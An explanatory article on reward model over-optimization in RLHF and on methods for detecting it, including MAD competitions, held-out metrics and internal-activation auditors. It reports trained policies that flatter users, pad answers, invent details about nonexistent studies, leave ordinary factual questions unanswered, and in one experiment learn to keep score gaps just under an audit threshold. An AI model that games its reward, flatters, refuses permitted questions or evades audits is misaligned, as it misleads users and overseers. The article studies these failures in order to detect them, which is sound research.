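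Suppose a reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. Under the original policy, errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses raises its average score by at least a point, with a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.013 nats. Producing errors above a million once in a million responses raises the score by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.00003 nats. If the error were instead normally distributed with standard deviation 1, producing errors above 1,000 once in a thousand responses would require a divergence of about 500 nats. A KL penalty is therefore effective against extreme errors only when their probability under the original policy falls quickly enough as they get larger.

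Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling and one based on Pythia. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for the text that Starling would score highest. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an ordinary average of 0.33, but it was so unlikely that producing it in 1% of responses would take about 13 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavier tails could still exist, because the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible text and scores are only indirect evidence about errors.

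This result makes the decline in gold score harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without bound if quality has no upper limit and errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They therefore suspect that error and quality were not independent in Gao's experiments, so the responses with the largest errors tended to be bad. OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the two open ones.

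### How length and flattery come to pay

Length is the best-measured example of a feature that reward models overvalue. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers edit summaries to improve them, then had other labelers and the reward models choose between the original and edited versions.

| Judge | Chose the improved version when it was longer | Chose it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People | 88.6% | 76.2% |
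| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 89.2% | 66.0% |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 86.8% | 63.6% |

(The paper's main text gives slightly different figures for shorter edits, 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for people.) People also favored the longer versions, perhaps with good reason, since adding a missing fact often improves a summary more than cutting a word does. But the gap between the columns is 12 points for people and 23 for both the larger and smaller reward models, which had learned a real preference and exaggerated it.

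Policies trained on these reward models wrote longer summaries. On news articles, which they had not been trained to summarize, the larger policy's summaries averaged 175 characters, compared with 127 for the policy trained only by imitation. On Reddit posts, length accounted for only about a third of the larger policy's advantage over imitation. After adjusting for length, people preferred the larger policy's summaries to human-written ones roughly 65% of the time, down about 5 percentage points. The token limit also kept the summaries from growing much, whereas a chatbot can usually write far longer answers. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

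In the same way, a reward model will learn to favor flattery if raters slightly prefer answers that agree with the user or praise the question. If raters choose the flattering answer 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal, the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a small score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

Optimization can greatly amplify a small preference for flattery. The best possible policy under a KL penalty with weight λ multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to add up to one. If flattery adds 0.2 to a response's score, the odds of flattery grow by a factor of e^(0.2/λ). If 5% of answers flattered the user at the start, 28% do so at λ = 0.10, 74% at λ = 0.05 (a setting that Stiennon and colleagues used), and almost all at λ = 0.02. The preference is invented, and the calculation assumes that flattery has no other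 effect on the score, but it shows how raters who are almost indifferent could produce a policy that flatters nearly everyone. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it had made the model too flattering.

The same arithmetic applies to any feature that is easy to produce and that raters slightly favor. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well without being more helpful, along with rare tokens that raise the score because of quirks in the reward model's training. The rare tokens are plainly errors by the reward model, but confidence and flattery may also appeal to the people who labeled the data.

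### What gold models leave out

A gold model can't detect this kind of problem because it was also trained on human choices, so it will probably reward flattery if the raters did. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup covers only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

The gold model and the proxies may also share mistakes, since in Gao's experiments they all came from the GPT-3 family. If both overrate an answer, human ratings could start to fall while the gold score is still rising. Once a policy has moved far enough, it also produces text that is unfamiliar to the gold model, whose scores could then be too high or too low. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from a different family than their proxies, which should reduce shared mistakes. Their noisy labels make the simulated rater less consistent, but independent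 mistakes average out over many comparisons, unlike a bias that most raters share.

Only human judges can determine how much this matters, and they are expensive. If a policy's win rate falls from 65% to 60% late in training, detecting that drop reliably (with 80% power at the 5% significance level) takes about 1,500 comparisons at each of the two points. Measuring the whole curve takes many more.

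Recent studies have mostly used people to check an automatic judge instead:

- *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) had two of its authors compare 200 pairs of responses drawn from all stages of a training run. They preferred the trained policy 70.0% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. Because the figures pool all the stages, they can't reveal a peak.
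- *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls dense human feedback throughout training infeasible. Two authors checked 24 evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the automatic ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors of that size could hide a modest decline.
- *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), on image generators, relied on one author's choices for 30 prompts.

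In all three, the judges were authors of the paper, who may notice different faults than ordinary users do. *RePO* (2025) also cites 2023 user studies by Dubois and others on over-optimization.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings more cheaply by simulating optimization on summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. The simulation gave more weight to items with high proxy scores. They proved that, for small changes, the gain in human rating is approximately Ad + Bd², where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. This has the same form as Gao's best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β.

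In the formula, A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation σ of the human ratings. With a perfect correlation, this gives σ√(2K), exactly the KL limit that Aouad and colleagues derived. B depends on how people rate items with unusually high or low proxy scores, which a validation correlation doesn't capture. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore improve human ratings equally at first, then diverge as optimization increases.

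Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the other 70%. Using both made the predictions more accurate than using A alone. But they tested only up to 0.10 nats, and choosing the better of two responses already moves a policy 0.19 nats, so the method covers only very gentle optimization and can't predict where a decline begins. In a small test with a policy trained by DPO, the gain, measured by a reward model rather than by people, was about half of what the idealized reweighting would have achieved at the same distance.

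## Finding failures by searching for disagreement between models

Vision scientists devised a test that collects human judgments only on items where two metrics disagree. If both metrics rank two pictures the same way, human judgments of those pictures can't show which metric is better. But when one metric scores the pictures as equal and the other scores them as far apart, human judgments provide evidence against one of the metrics.

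### Holding one metric fixed

*Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) introduces the test with two simple theories of the contrast between a bright square and its darker background. One theory equates contrast with the difference in brightness between the square and the background, and the other with that difference divided by the background's brightness.

Suppose a screen can show brightness from 10 to 100, and we start with a square of 40 on a background of 20. The difference is 20, and the ratio of the difference to the background is 1. To test the difference theory, we keep the difference at 20 and make the ratio as large and as small as the screen allows, which gives a square of 30 on 10 (a ratio of 2) and a square of 100 on 80 (a ratio of 0.25). The difference theory predicts equal contrast, so it is wrong if the contrasts look clearly different to people.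 To test the ratio theory, we keep the ratio at 1 and make the difference as small and as large as possible, which gives 20 on 10 and 100 on 50. These two pairs are a harder test of the theories than dozens of randomly chosen squares would be.

For image metrics, a computer has to search for the extremes. Wang and Simoncelli compared squared error with SSIM as follows:

1. Add random noise to a photograph and record both scores.
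2. Change the pixels to raise SSIM as far as possible without changing the squared error. Then go back to the noisy picture and lower SSIM as far as possible in the same way.
3. Show people the two results beside the original and ask which looks better.
4. Swap the roles, holding SSIM fixed while lowering and raising the squared error.

All pictures with the same squared error lie at the same distance from the original, as if on the surface of a sphere, and the search in step 2 moves over that surface. Write g₁ for the gradient of the fixed metric and g₂ for the gradient of the other. The search moves along

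g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / g₁·g₁) g₁

which is g₂ with the part that would change the fixed metric removed. Because the surface is curved, each step drifts slightly off it, and a small correction along g₁ brings the picture back.

In one example, the noise changed a typical pixel by 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255. The search then found two pictures with exactly the same squared error as the noisy picture. One looked very good, while the other had lost much of the original's structure, so squared error had clearly failed. SSIM failed less badly. Both pictures with equal SSIM had obvious faults, but the one with the higher squared error looked worse because its damage was concentrated in a few areas.

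plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage*, the guide to a current software version of the method, shows what such damage can look like. Raising the squared error of a portrait of Marie Curie at constant SSIM turned the two grays of her collar into black and white. SSIM largely ignores local changes in contrast like this one.

### What five viewers saw

Wang and Simoncelli repeated the procedure on ten photographs at ten noise levels, which gave 200 pairs. Five people, one of them an author, judged every pair twice. At the lowest noise levels they were guessing. At medium and high levels they could distinguish pictures with equal squared error much more easily than pictures with equal SSIM, so SSIM matched their judgments better.

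The viewers disagreed about the equal-SSIM pictures at high noise levels. In an earlier trial, Wang and Simoncelli (2005) tested five people on one example. All five made the same choice between the two pictures with equal squared error. Between the two with equal SSIM, one person chose the first picture both times, two chose the second both times, and two changed their minds. An average near 50% can therefore mean either that people see no difference or that they see one but disagree about which picture is worse, and it supports the metric only in the first case.

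A clear difference between the two pictures is strong evidence against the fixed metric, but finding no difference proves little, because the search can get stuck before it reaches the real extremes. The test also can't show that the winner is a good metric. Wang and Simoncelli add that the pictures may be highly unnatural, so a failure on them might only mean that the metric needs a narrower range of use. But unnatural pictures are relevant for a metric used in training, since training can produce them too.

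### Sixteen metrics and a pool of pictures

The original method follows gradients, which is impractical for many metrics, and compares only two metrics at a time. In *Group MAD Competition*, Ma, Wu and colleagues searched a large pool of pictures instead of synthesizing them. They collected over 200,000 photographs from the web, discarded any with visible faults, and kept 4,744. They then applied JPEG compression, JPEG 2000 compression, noise and blur to each photograph at five strengths, producing 94,880 distorted pictures.

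Each of 16 metrics took a turn as the "defender", with the other 15 as "attackers". The defender's scores divided the pool into six quality levels, each containing pictures with nearly the same score. For each attacker, the pictures it scored highest and lowest in each level formed a pair. This gave 16 × 15 × 6 = 1,440 pairs. That number doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a larger pool would take more computation but no more human time. Adding a seventeenth metric would require 192 new pairs.

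Thirty-one people marked their preference on a slider from −100 to 100, and one was excluded from the analysis for erratic answers. If viewers prefer the picture that the attacker scores higher by 60 points, the attacker gets 0.6 for "aggressiveness" and the defender gets 0.4 for "resistance". A metric that is accurate on most pictures but fails badly on a few can score well on aggressiveness and poorly on resistance.

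MS-SSIM ranked first. When it scored two pictures as equal and SSIM scored them as far apart as possible, the pictures looked about equally good. With the roles reversed, one picture looked drastically better than the other.

Ma and colleagues also found that PSNR ranked above SSIM, the reverse of the usual result on LIVE. An attacker in their test could pick pictures of two different scenes, whereas the 2008 test compared versions of one photograph. The group ranking therefore depends partly on whether a metric's scores are comparable across scenes. This difference may explain why the ranking seems to contradict the 2008 test, since pictures with equal PSNR have equal squared error.

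Metrics that learn from ratings mostly did poorly, despite excellent results on small databases. They had probably overfitted to the few scenes in LIVE, the database on which Ma and colleagues trained them. Unfamiliar distortions can't be the reason, because LIVE contains all four kinds of distortion in the pool. Wang and Ma (2020), in *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment*, likewise note that neural network metrics with high correlations can easily fail this test.

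Ma and colleagues also ran the competition on CSIQ, a database of 866 distorted pictures that people had already rated. The competition's two rankings there correlated at 0.953 and 0.941 with a conventional ranking by prediction error. The rankings on CSIQ and on the large pool correlated at only 0.618 for aggressiveness and 0.726 for resistance. These figures are rough because there were only 16 metrics, but they suggest that changing the pictures affected the rankings more than changing how pairs were chosen. The search can only find failures on pictures in the pool, and this pool had no GAN-generated pictures.

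### Ten reward models

*Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) applied the same idea to language models, using disagreements among eight of them to choose what human judges would assess. Luo, Cao and colleagues extended it to reward models in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (January 2026).

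Luo and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from six public test collections and had them rewritten into harder variants, so that the reward models were less likely to have seen them. For each prompt, five language models drawn from a group of 20 each wrote a response. Ten reward models scored all 5,000 responses. Because reward models use different scales, Luo and colleagues converted each model's scores to a range from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest score in the pool and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest scores.

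Write s_A(a₁) for reward model A's converted score for response a₁. The discrepancy between models A and B on two responses to the same prompt is

D = |[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

Here are invented scores for two pairs of responses.

| | A's scores for a₁ and a₂ | B's scores for a₁ and a₂ | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.50, 0.60 | \|0.40 − (−0.10)\| = 0.50 |
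| Pair 2 | 0.60, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.70 | \|0.10 − (−0.50)\| = 0.60 |

The competition would select pair 2. In the actual competition, Luo and colleagues took the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, which gave 450 cases. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each case, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

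Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with the judge in 91.6% of its cases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it ranks high on RewardBench 2. (The percentages probably come from a larger run with 100 cases per pairing. With ten per pairing, each model appears in 90 cases, and no whole number out of 90 gives 91.6%.)

Each rate is the share of a model's disagreements with other models in which the judge preferred the same response it did. When two reward models prefer opposite responses, exactly one of them agrees with the judge. The last-placed model differed from the judge in about three quarters of its disagreements with the other nine, though its accuracy on ordinary pairs could be far higher.

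### The model that fell to last place

Luo and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign that fixed benchmarks overestimate this model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers' paper introducing the model, gives reasons to doubt that interpretation. The table compares an older Skywork model with three from the V2 series. The last column shows accuracy on the human votes that Frick and colleagues collected.

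| Reward model | Agreement with judge | RewardBench 2 | Human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1 | 62.1 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.2 | 70.6 |
| V2, Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7 | 69.1 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1 | 77.3 |

All three V2 models beat the older one on both benchmarks but lost to it in the competition. Tuning to RewardBench 2 wouldn't easily explain why they also led on votes from ordinary users.

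Both results can be true, because the competition examines so few cases. Five responses per prompt give ten possible pairs, or 10,000 across the pool, and the search picks ten of these for each pairing of models. A reward model could lose all ten and still be right more often than its opponent on the other 9,990. Extreme cases still matter to developers, since best-of-n and training favor responses with extreme scores. But how much an extreme disagreement matters depends on what the losing model preferred.

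In one published case, the prompt is a question about what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both responses correctly debunk the myth of mass suicide. The V2 model scored the shorter one 0.907 and the longer one 0.319, while another reward model, ArmoRM, slightly preferred the longer one, and so did the judge. Luo and colleagues count this as a bias toward short answers. A developer worried about reward models that overvalue length might see it as a minor fault or even progress. A policy trained on this preference would write shorter correct answers, which is much less harmful than learning to write false ones.

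The top-ranked model's result is easier to interpret. The model had already led the original RewardBench, and its developers wrote in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that they couldn't tell whether such scores reflected overfitting. Its success on rewritten prompts is some evidence against overfitting.

### The judge

In three of the five published cases, including the lemming one, the judge chose the broader or more detailed answer over one that a V2 model preferred. If language model judges generally favor thorough, well-formatted answers, the competition would penalize any reward model that had learned not to. The paper gives reasons for the verdicts, such as better structure, but the judge was instructed to return only a choice, so the reasons can't have come from the judge.

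Luo and colleagues tested the judge on 200 of the selected pairs. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4-Plus, agreed with it on 95.0% and 96.0% of the pairs, and the majority vote of three language researchers agreed with it on 94.5%. Even if the judge was wrong whenever it disagreed with the researchers, correcting those errors would not raise a model's score from 24.9% to 50%.

That agreement strongly supports the verdicts, but it is surprisingly high, since labelers in the summarization experiments agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. The selected responses may have differed more in quality than those summaries did, or the researchers may have shared the judge's standards. Knowing how often the three researchers agreed with each other would help settle this, but the paper doesn't report it. Ordinary users might also value a short answer more than researchers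 comparing answers carefully do.

Training on the verdicts can improve a reward model's performance on other tests. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of them, its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, although it got worse in two of the six areas.

They also repeated the competition five times with new prompts and responses, and most models kept the same rank or moved by one place. Choosing pairs at random gave much less stable rankings. This shows that the result is repeatable, but it could still be wrong, because a judge with a consistent bias would also produce stable rankings. No direct reply to the paper seems to have appeared by December 2026.

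### How the scale affects the search

In the worked example, suppose model B gives one response elsewhere in the pool such a low score that B's range doubles. All of B's converted gaps then halve. The discrepancy falls from 0.50 to 0.45 for pair 1 and from 0.60 to 0.35 for pair 2, so the competition now selects pair 1 instead of pair 2, even though neither model's original scores for either pair have changed.

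This problem affects the older methods less. Stretching a metric's scale doesn't change which pictures it scores as equal or which it scores highest, so the 2008 procedure finds the same extremes on any scale. In the group version, an attacker's scale doesn't affect which pictures it selects either, and only the defender's quality levels depend on scale. Ma and colleagues set those levels after fitting every metric's scores to human ratings. The reward model competition subtracts one model's gap from another's, so its choices depend on how widely each model's scores are spread.

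In one published case, ArmoRM scored two physics explanations 0.021 and 0.694, while a V2 model scored them 0.389 and 0.292. The gap between ArmoRM's scores accounted for 87% of the discrepancy. The V2 model only slightly preferred the first explanation, but the competition counted this as a loss like any other, and the paper describes it as a systematic failure. In the other four cases, the V2 model had the wider gap. This kind of search mostly examines the strongest preferences of models with widely spread scores, and it can overlook those of models whose scores lie close together.

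The formula can also give a high discrepancy to a pair when both models favor the same response. If A scores two responses 0.95 and 0.15 and B scores them 0.55 and 0.45, the discrepancy is 0.70, higher than for either pair in the example, though both models score the first response higher. Such pairs don't affect the ranking, so human judgments of them are wasted. They seem to have been rare in practice, since the ten agreement rates average 49.9% and would average exactly 50% if the two models had favored different responses in every case.

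Requiring opposite preferences would be a simple fix. Converting scores to ranks, or dividing them by their standard deviation, would reduce the influence of a single extreme response. Luo and colleagues don't report whether such changes would alter the ranking.

### Errors that the models share

If reward models A and B both overrate a response by 0.3, the error appears in both halves of the formula and cancels. If every reward model in a competition overrates flattery by a similar amount, that shared error doesn't lead the search to select flattering answers, and the final ranking looks the same as if the fault didn't exist.

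A search for disagreement misses cases where both models make the same error, and these can be common. *I Am Going MAD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites two well-known image classifiers (programs that name the object in a photograph) that gave the same wrong label to 3,149 of 7,500 photographs, or 42%. The photographs came from a collection of especially hard cases, so the share would be lower on ordinary ones.

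The problem is worse for reward models. A classifier can choose among hundreds of labels, so two classifiers can disagree and both be wrong, as happened on 13.6% of the images that Wang, Chen and colleagues selected in a competition among 11 classifiers. When two reward models compare the same two responses, they can both be wrong only if they both prefer the worse one, so a search for disagreement misses every error they share.

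Many of the ten reward models are also closely related, which makes shared errors more likely. Skywork developed five of them. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), a sixth, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, extends one of those five, and the two older Skywork models were trained on the same 80,000 preference pairs. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) lists Gemma 2 27B as the base model for the two top-ranked models. As that paper's title suggests, reward models built on the same language model may inherit the same biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) already accounts for shared training data when interpreting patterns common to two of its reward models.

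Adding a less closely related model can expose an error that the other models share, provided it doesn't make the same mistake. It will then disagree with all of them on the affected responses, and people can decide which is right. A judge that shares the error would agree with the majority and make the only correct model look like the worst. This is a good reason to use human judges when one model disagrees with all the others, although people can share a bias with the models that learned from their choices.

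Developers could also show people a random sample of the pairs that all the models agree on. If people found no mistakes in 100 such pairs, the rate of shared errors would probably be below 3%. That would be reassuring for ordinary use but less so for heavy optimization, which can make rare overrated answers common.

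## Checking a score while it is being optimized

A policy changes at every training step, so a reward model that tracked human judgment at the start may not do so later. Developers can check for this with numbers the training run already produces, or by collecting human judgments, which takes hours of work at each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy). The training numbers mostly show that something has changed, so developers need the human judgments to find out whether people like the change.

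### Out-of-range scores and growing divergence

The simplest check is to compare the policy's proxy scores with those in the validation set. If 99% of validation responses scored below 3 and the policy now averages 3.5, the proxy's published accuracy is weak evidence of how well it judges the policy's current output. VMAF scores above 100 were a warning of this kind. But a high score doesn't prove failure, because best-of-100 sampling picks from the top 1% of responses by design, and a policy that has really improved will also score higher.

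An ordinary score doesn't rule out reward hacking either. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared 500 good answers with 500 that exploited the reward model, all scoring above 0.85. The two groups averaged 0.91 and 0.89. The close averages are expected because Beigi and colleagues chose answers with similar scores, but a score threshold can't separate such answers.

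*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) compares the whole distributions of proxy and gold rewards every 300 steps, because comparing only their means can miss differences among the highest-scoring responses, which have more influence on training.

Growing KL divergence doesn't show whether the policy is getting better or worse. In the earlier invented example, the share of flattering answers grows from 5% to 74%. If nothing else about the answers changes, the divergence is 0.74 ln(0.74/0.05) + 0.26 ln(0.26/0.95), or only 1.7 nats. OpenAI's summarization policy reached 18 nats and people still liked its summaries. A KL limit loose enough to allow that improvement would not have stopped the flattery.

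Policies can exploit a reward model under an ordinary KL penalty too. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small policies with such a penalty and tracked a gold reward. In one run, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat until step 600, while the proxy kept rising. The share of the total proxy gain that the gold reward didn't match grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. The penalty probably kept the gold reward from falling, since it fell slightly in a run with a weaker penalty. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that severe over-optimization routinely occurs even under strict KL limits.

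### A metric kept out of the optimization

A held-out metric is one the developer uses only for checking. If the target score rises and the held-out metric stays flat, as happened with the unseen speech predictor, most of the gain probably comes from errors specific to the target. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a language model trained on medical questions and rewarded for meeting written criteria. On a separate test, its gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising for another 360 steps, to 72%.

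A rise in the held-out metric is weaker evidence than a flat line, especially if both metrics learned from the same ratings. In a simple model, the target is q + s + e₁ and the held-out metric is q + s + e₂, where q is human judgment, s is an error both learned from the ratings, and e₁ and e₂ are their separate errors. If these parts are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a higher target score raises q, s and e₁ in proportion to their variances, on average. If those variances are 2, 1 and 1, a gain of 1 in the target includes 0.5 from q and 0.25 from s, so the held-out metric rises by 0.75 while human judgment rises by only 0.5.

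Late in training, the policy's outputs may differ little in real quality. When the variance of q is near zero, a gain of 1 in the target includes 0.5 of error shared with the held-out metric, so the held-out metric rises by 0.5 while people see no improvement.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, found this problem in machine translation. They used COMET, a neural translation metric, to choose among 20 candidate translations from English into Chinese, then scored the chosen translations with other metrics.

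| Metric | Ordinary output | Chosen by COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 87.22 | 88.38 |
| COMETKiwi | 81.23 | 81.95 |
| xCOMET (with reference) | 87.27 | 87.95 |
| BLEURT | 72.89 | 72.55 |
| chrF | 43.23 | 39.75 |
| BLEU | 44.46 | 40.21 |

COMETKiwi and xCOMET are closely related to COMET, and either would have confirmed the improvement if a developer had used it as the held-out metric. BLEU and chrF, which count words and characters shared with a reference translation, fell by about four points. They are crude, so their fall doesn't prove that the translations got worse. But Pombal and colleagues also compared COMET with human scores of individual translations and again found that COMET overstated the gains.

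Agreement between related reward models can mislead in the same way. Wang and colleagues averaged two Skywork models to get their gold reward. The two models agreed with each other on 91.4% of 444 test pairs, but judges from unrelated model families agreed with the average on only 85% to 87%.

A held-out metric also becomes less useful once developers use it to choose between policies. Suppose a team trains 20 equally good policies and keeps the one with the highest held-out score. If the metric's error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the winner's score will be about 0.19 too high on average, because the best of 20 normal draws lies 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The team needs another metric, or people, to evaluate the winner. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics should follow the same good practices but that neither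 should replace the other, partly because a few benchmarks would then determine what everyone optimizes.

A check weakens faster when its results are used in training. Wang and colleagues tried a "targeted audit", which replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward, minus any fine, whenever the proxy's score exceeded another reward model's by more than a fixed threshold. They found a small excess of responses whose score gap was just below the threshold, an early sign that the policy had learned to avoid the audit.

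### Unusual representations inside the reward model

A reward model turns each response into a long list of internal activations before it computes a score. A response that exploits the model may produce unusual activations even if its score is ordinary. Miao and colleagues used this idea to build a detector in *InfoRM* (2024). InfoRM is a reward model with an information bottleneck, meaning that training favors internal representations that help predict people's choices and penalizes other information about the text.

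One check on a policy groups its responses into clusters by their InfoRM representations. For each cluster, it multiplies the number of responses by the distance from the cluster's center to the nearest response of the starting policy, then adds up the results. In a run trained with an ordinary reward model, this total jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The check has some delay and requires running the policy on a test set.

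A later version, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), switched to the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction. Suppose they vary with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A new response 2 units from the average in the first direction is 2 standard deviations out, and about 14% of ordinary responses would lie at least that far out. A response 0.5 units from the average in the other direction is 5 standard deviations out, which would happen about four times in a million. Plain distance would wrongly rank the first response as more unusual than the second.

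Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses should be as unusual, and they report the share of outliers. That share should be about 1% at the start, and a sharp rise is a warning sign of reward hacking. They found this pattern on four language models and 15 datasets. However, GPT-4 labeled the "hacked" responses by looking for excessive caution, off-topic answers and repetition, so the results are weaker evidence about other faults, such as fluent falsehoods. The method also requires an InfoRM model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representations didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses.

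Distance can also mislead in both directions. A policy that learns a useful new skill may produce outliers, and one that exploits the reward model may not. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies whose responses were closer to the center of the reward model's training data were also the ones on which an ensemble of reward models was most uncertain. (That comparison used another distance measure, so it doesn't directly test InfoRM.)

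Beigi and colleagues instead trained a detector on examples of exploitation. A language model learned to exploit a fixed reward model, while a small network, the auditor, learned to recognize the exploits from the reward model's activations. The auditor's average AUC was 0.82, meaning it rated a random good response above a random exploit 82% of the time. They also report that it misclassified only 4% to 9% of responses of either kind. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results must come from different test sets, and the AUC of 0.82 seems safer to rely on.

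Even with the better figures, the auditor would raise many false alarms when exploits are rare. If 200 of 10,000 responses are exploits and the auditor is wrong 7% of the time on both kinds, it flags 186 exploits and 686 good responses, so only about a fifth of the flagged responses are exploits. The auditor also transferred poorly to unfamiliar kinds of exploit. Its AUC (0.5 for guessing) was 0.75 to 0.77 between flattery and excessive length, but 0.55 to 0.62 between either of those and cheating on programming tests. Beigi and colleagues add that it may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data.

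Other detectors have similar figures. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs a reward function from a model's responses before and after training, splits it into interpretable features, and reports an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 and over 90% precision, though precision depends heavily on how common exploits are in the test. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, test the policy instead of the reward model. They measure how well the policy can predict which wrong answers the proxy would accept. This measure predicted later exploitation while visible exploitation was still rare, which could give developers time to act.

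### Probes for particular faults

A probe is a set of prompts that tests for one kind of bad behavior. Wang and colleagues asked their policies about 300 studies, laws, companies and other things that don't exist. Policies trained on one proxy invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained on another proxy mostly avoided this, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before training. The gold reward had only leveled off, so the average score didn't show how much the behavior had changed. A probe is easy to run and interpret, but it detects only faults that someone thought to look for.

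Reading the training logs can reveal faults that nobody anticipated. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes six runs in which a known bias, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, was planted in the judge supplying the reward. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. Automatic monitors that read responses one step at a time missed it in three of the runs. An AI agent that compared early and late responses found it in all six, and its estimates of when it began were off by 20 steps on average and 82 at worst. A single response may look fine, and the fault becomes obvious only when the same phrase appears in every late response and in few early ones.

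A general benchmark would have been a poor way to detect the problem in that experiment. The policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the planted bias. But it scored higher than the unbiased policy on Arena-Hard, 10.5 to 8.5, and the language model that judges answers for that benchmark may have rewarded the self-praise too.

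### How many human comparisons

The most direct check is to show people responses from a checkpoint beside responses from the starting policy and ask which they prefer. If the checkpoint's true win rate is 55%, the number of independent comparisons needed to tell it from 50% is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The required sample size depends strongly on how large the difference is.

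| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 85 |

The comparisons must be independent. Ten people judging the same pair of responses provide less information than ten people judging different pairs. If judgments of the same pair have a correlation of 0.1, collecting ten per pair multiplies the variance of the estimated win rate by 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9, so 780 judgments provide only as much information as about 410 independent ones. Adding prompts is usually better than adding raters per prompt for estimating a policy's win rate.

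Comparing two checkpoints directly also saves work. Detecting the drop from 65% to 60% considered earlier takes about 3,000 comparisons if people compare each checkpoint with the starting policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better checkpoint should beat the other 55.3% of the time, and detecting that takes about 700 comparisons.

### Showing that two versions are equally good

Suppose a new checkpoint wins 52% of 400 comparisons against an older one. The 95% interval runs from 47% to 57%, so the difference is not statistically significant. As in the first VQEG test, that doesn't show the checkpoints are equal, since the data are compatible with a real advantage of several points.

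An equivalence test assumes that two checkpoints differ by a meaningful amount unless the data show otherwise. The developer first decides what difference would be too small to matter, say 5 points either side of a 50% win rate. Two one-sided tests then check whether the data rule out a win rate of 45% or lower and a win rate of 55% or higher. If both succeed at the 5% level, the developer can call the checkpoints equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%. The example fails because its interval is 48% to 56%. If two checkpoints really are equal, about 860 comparisons give an 80% chance of passing both tests. A developer who only wants to rule out a meaningful decline can run just the test against 45%.

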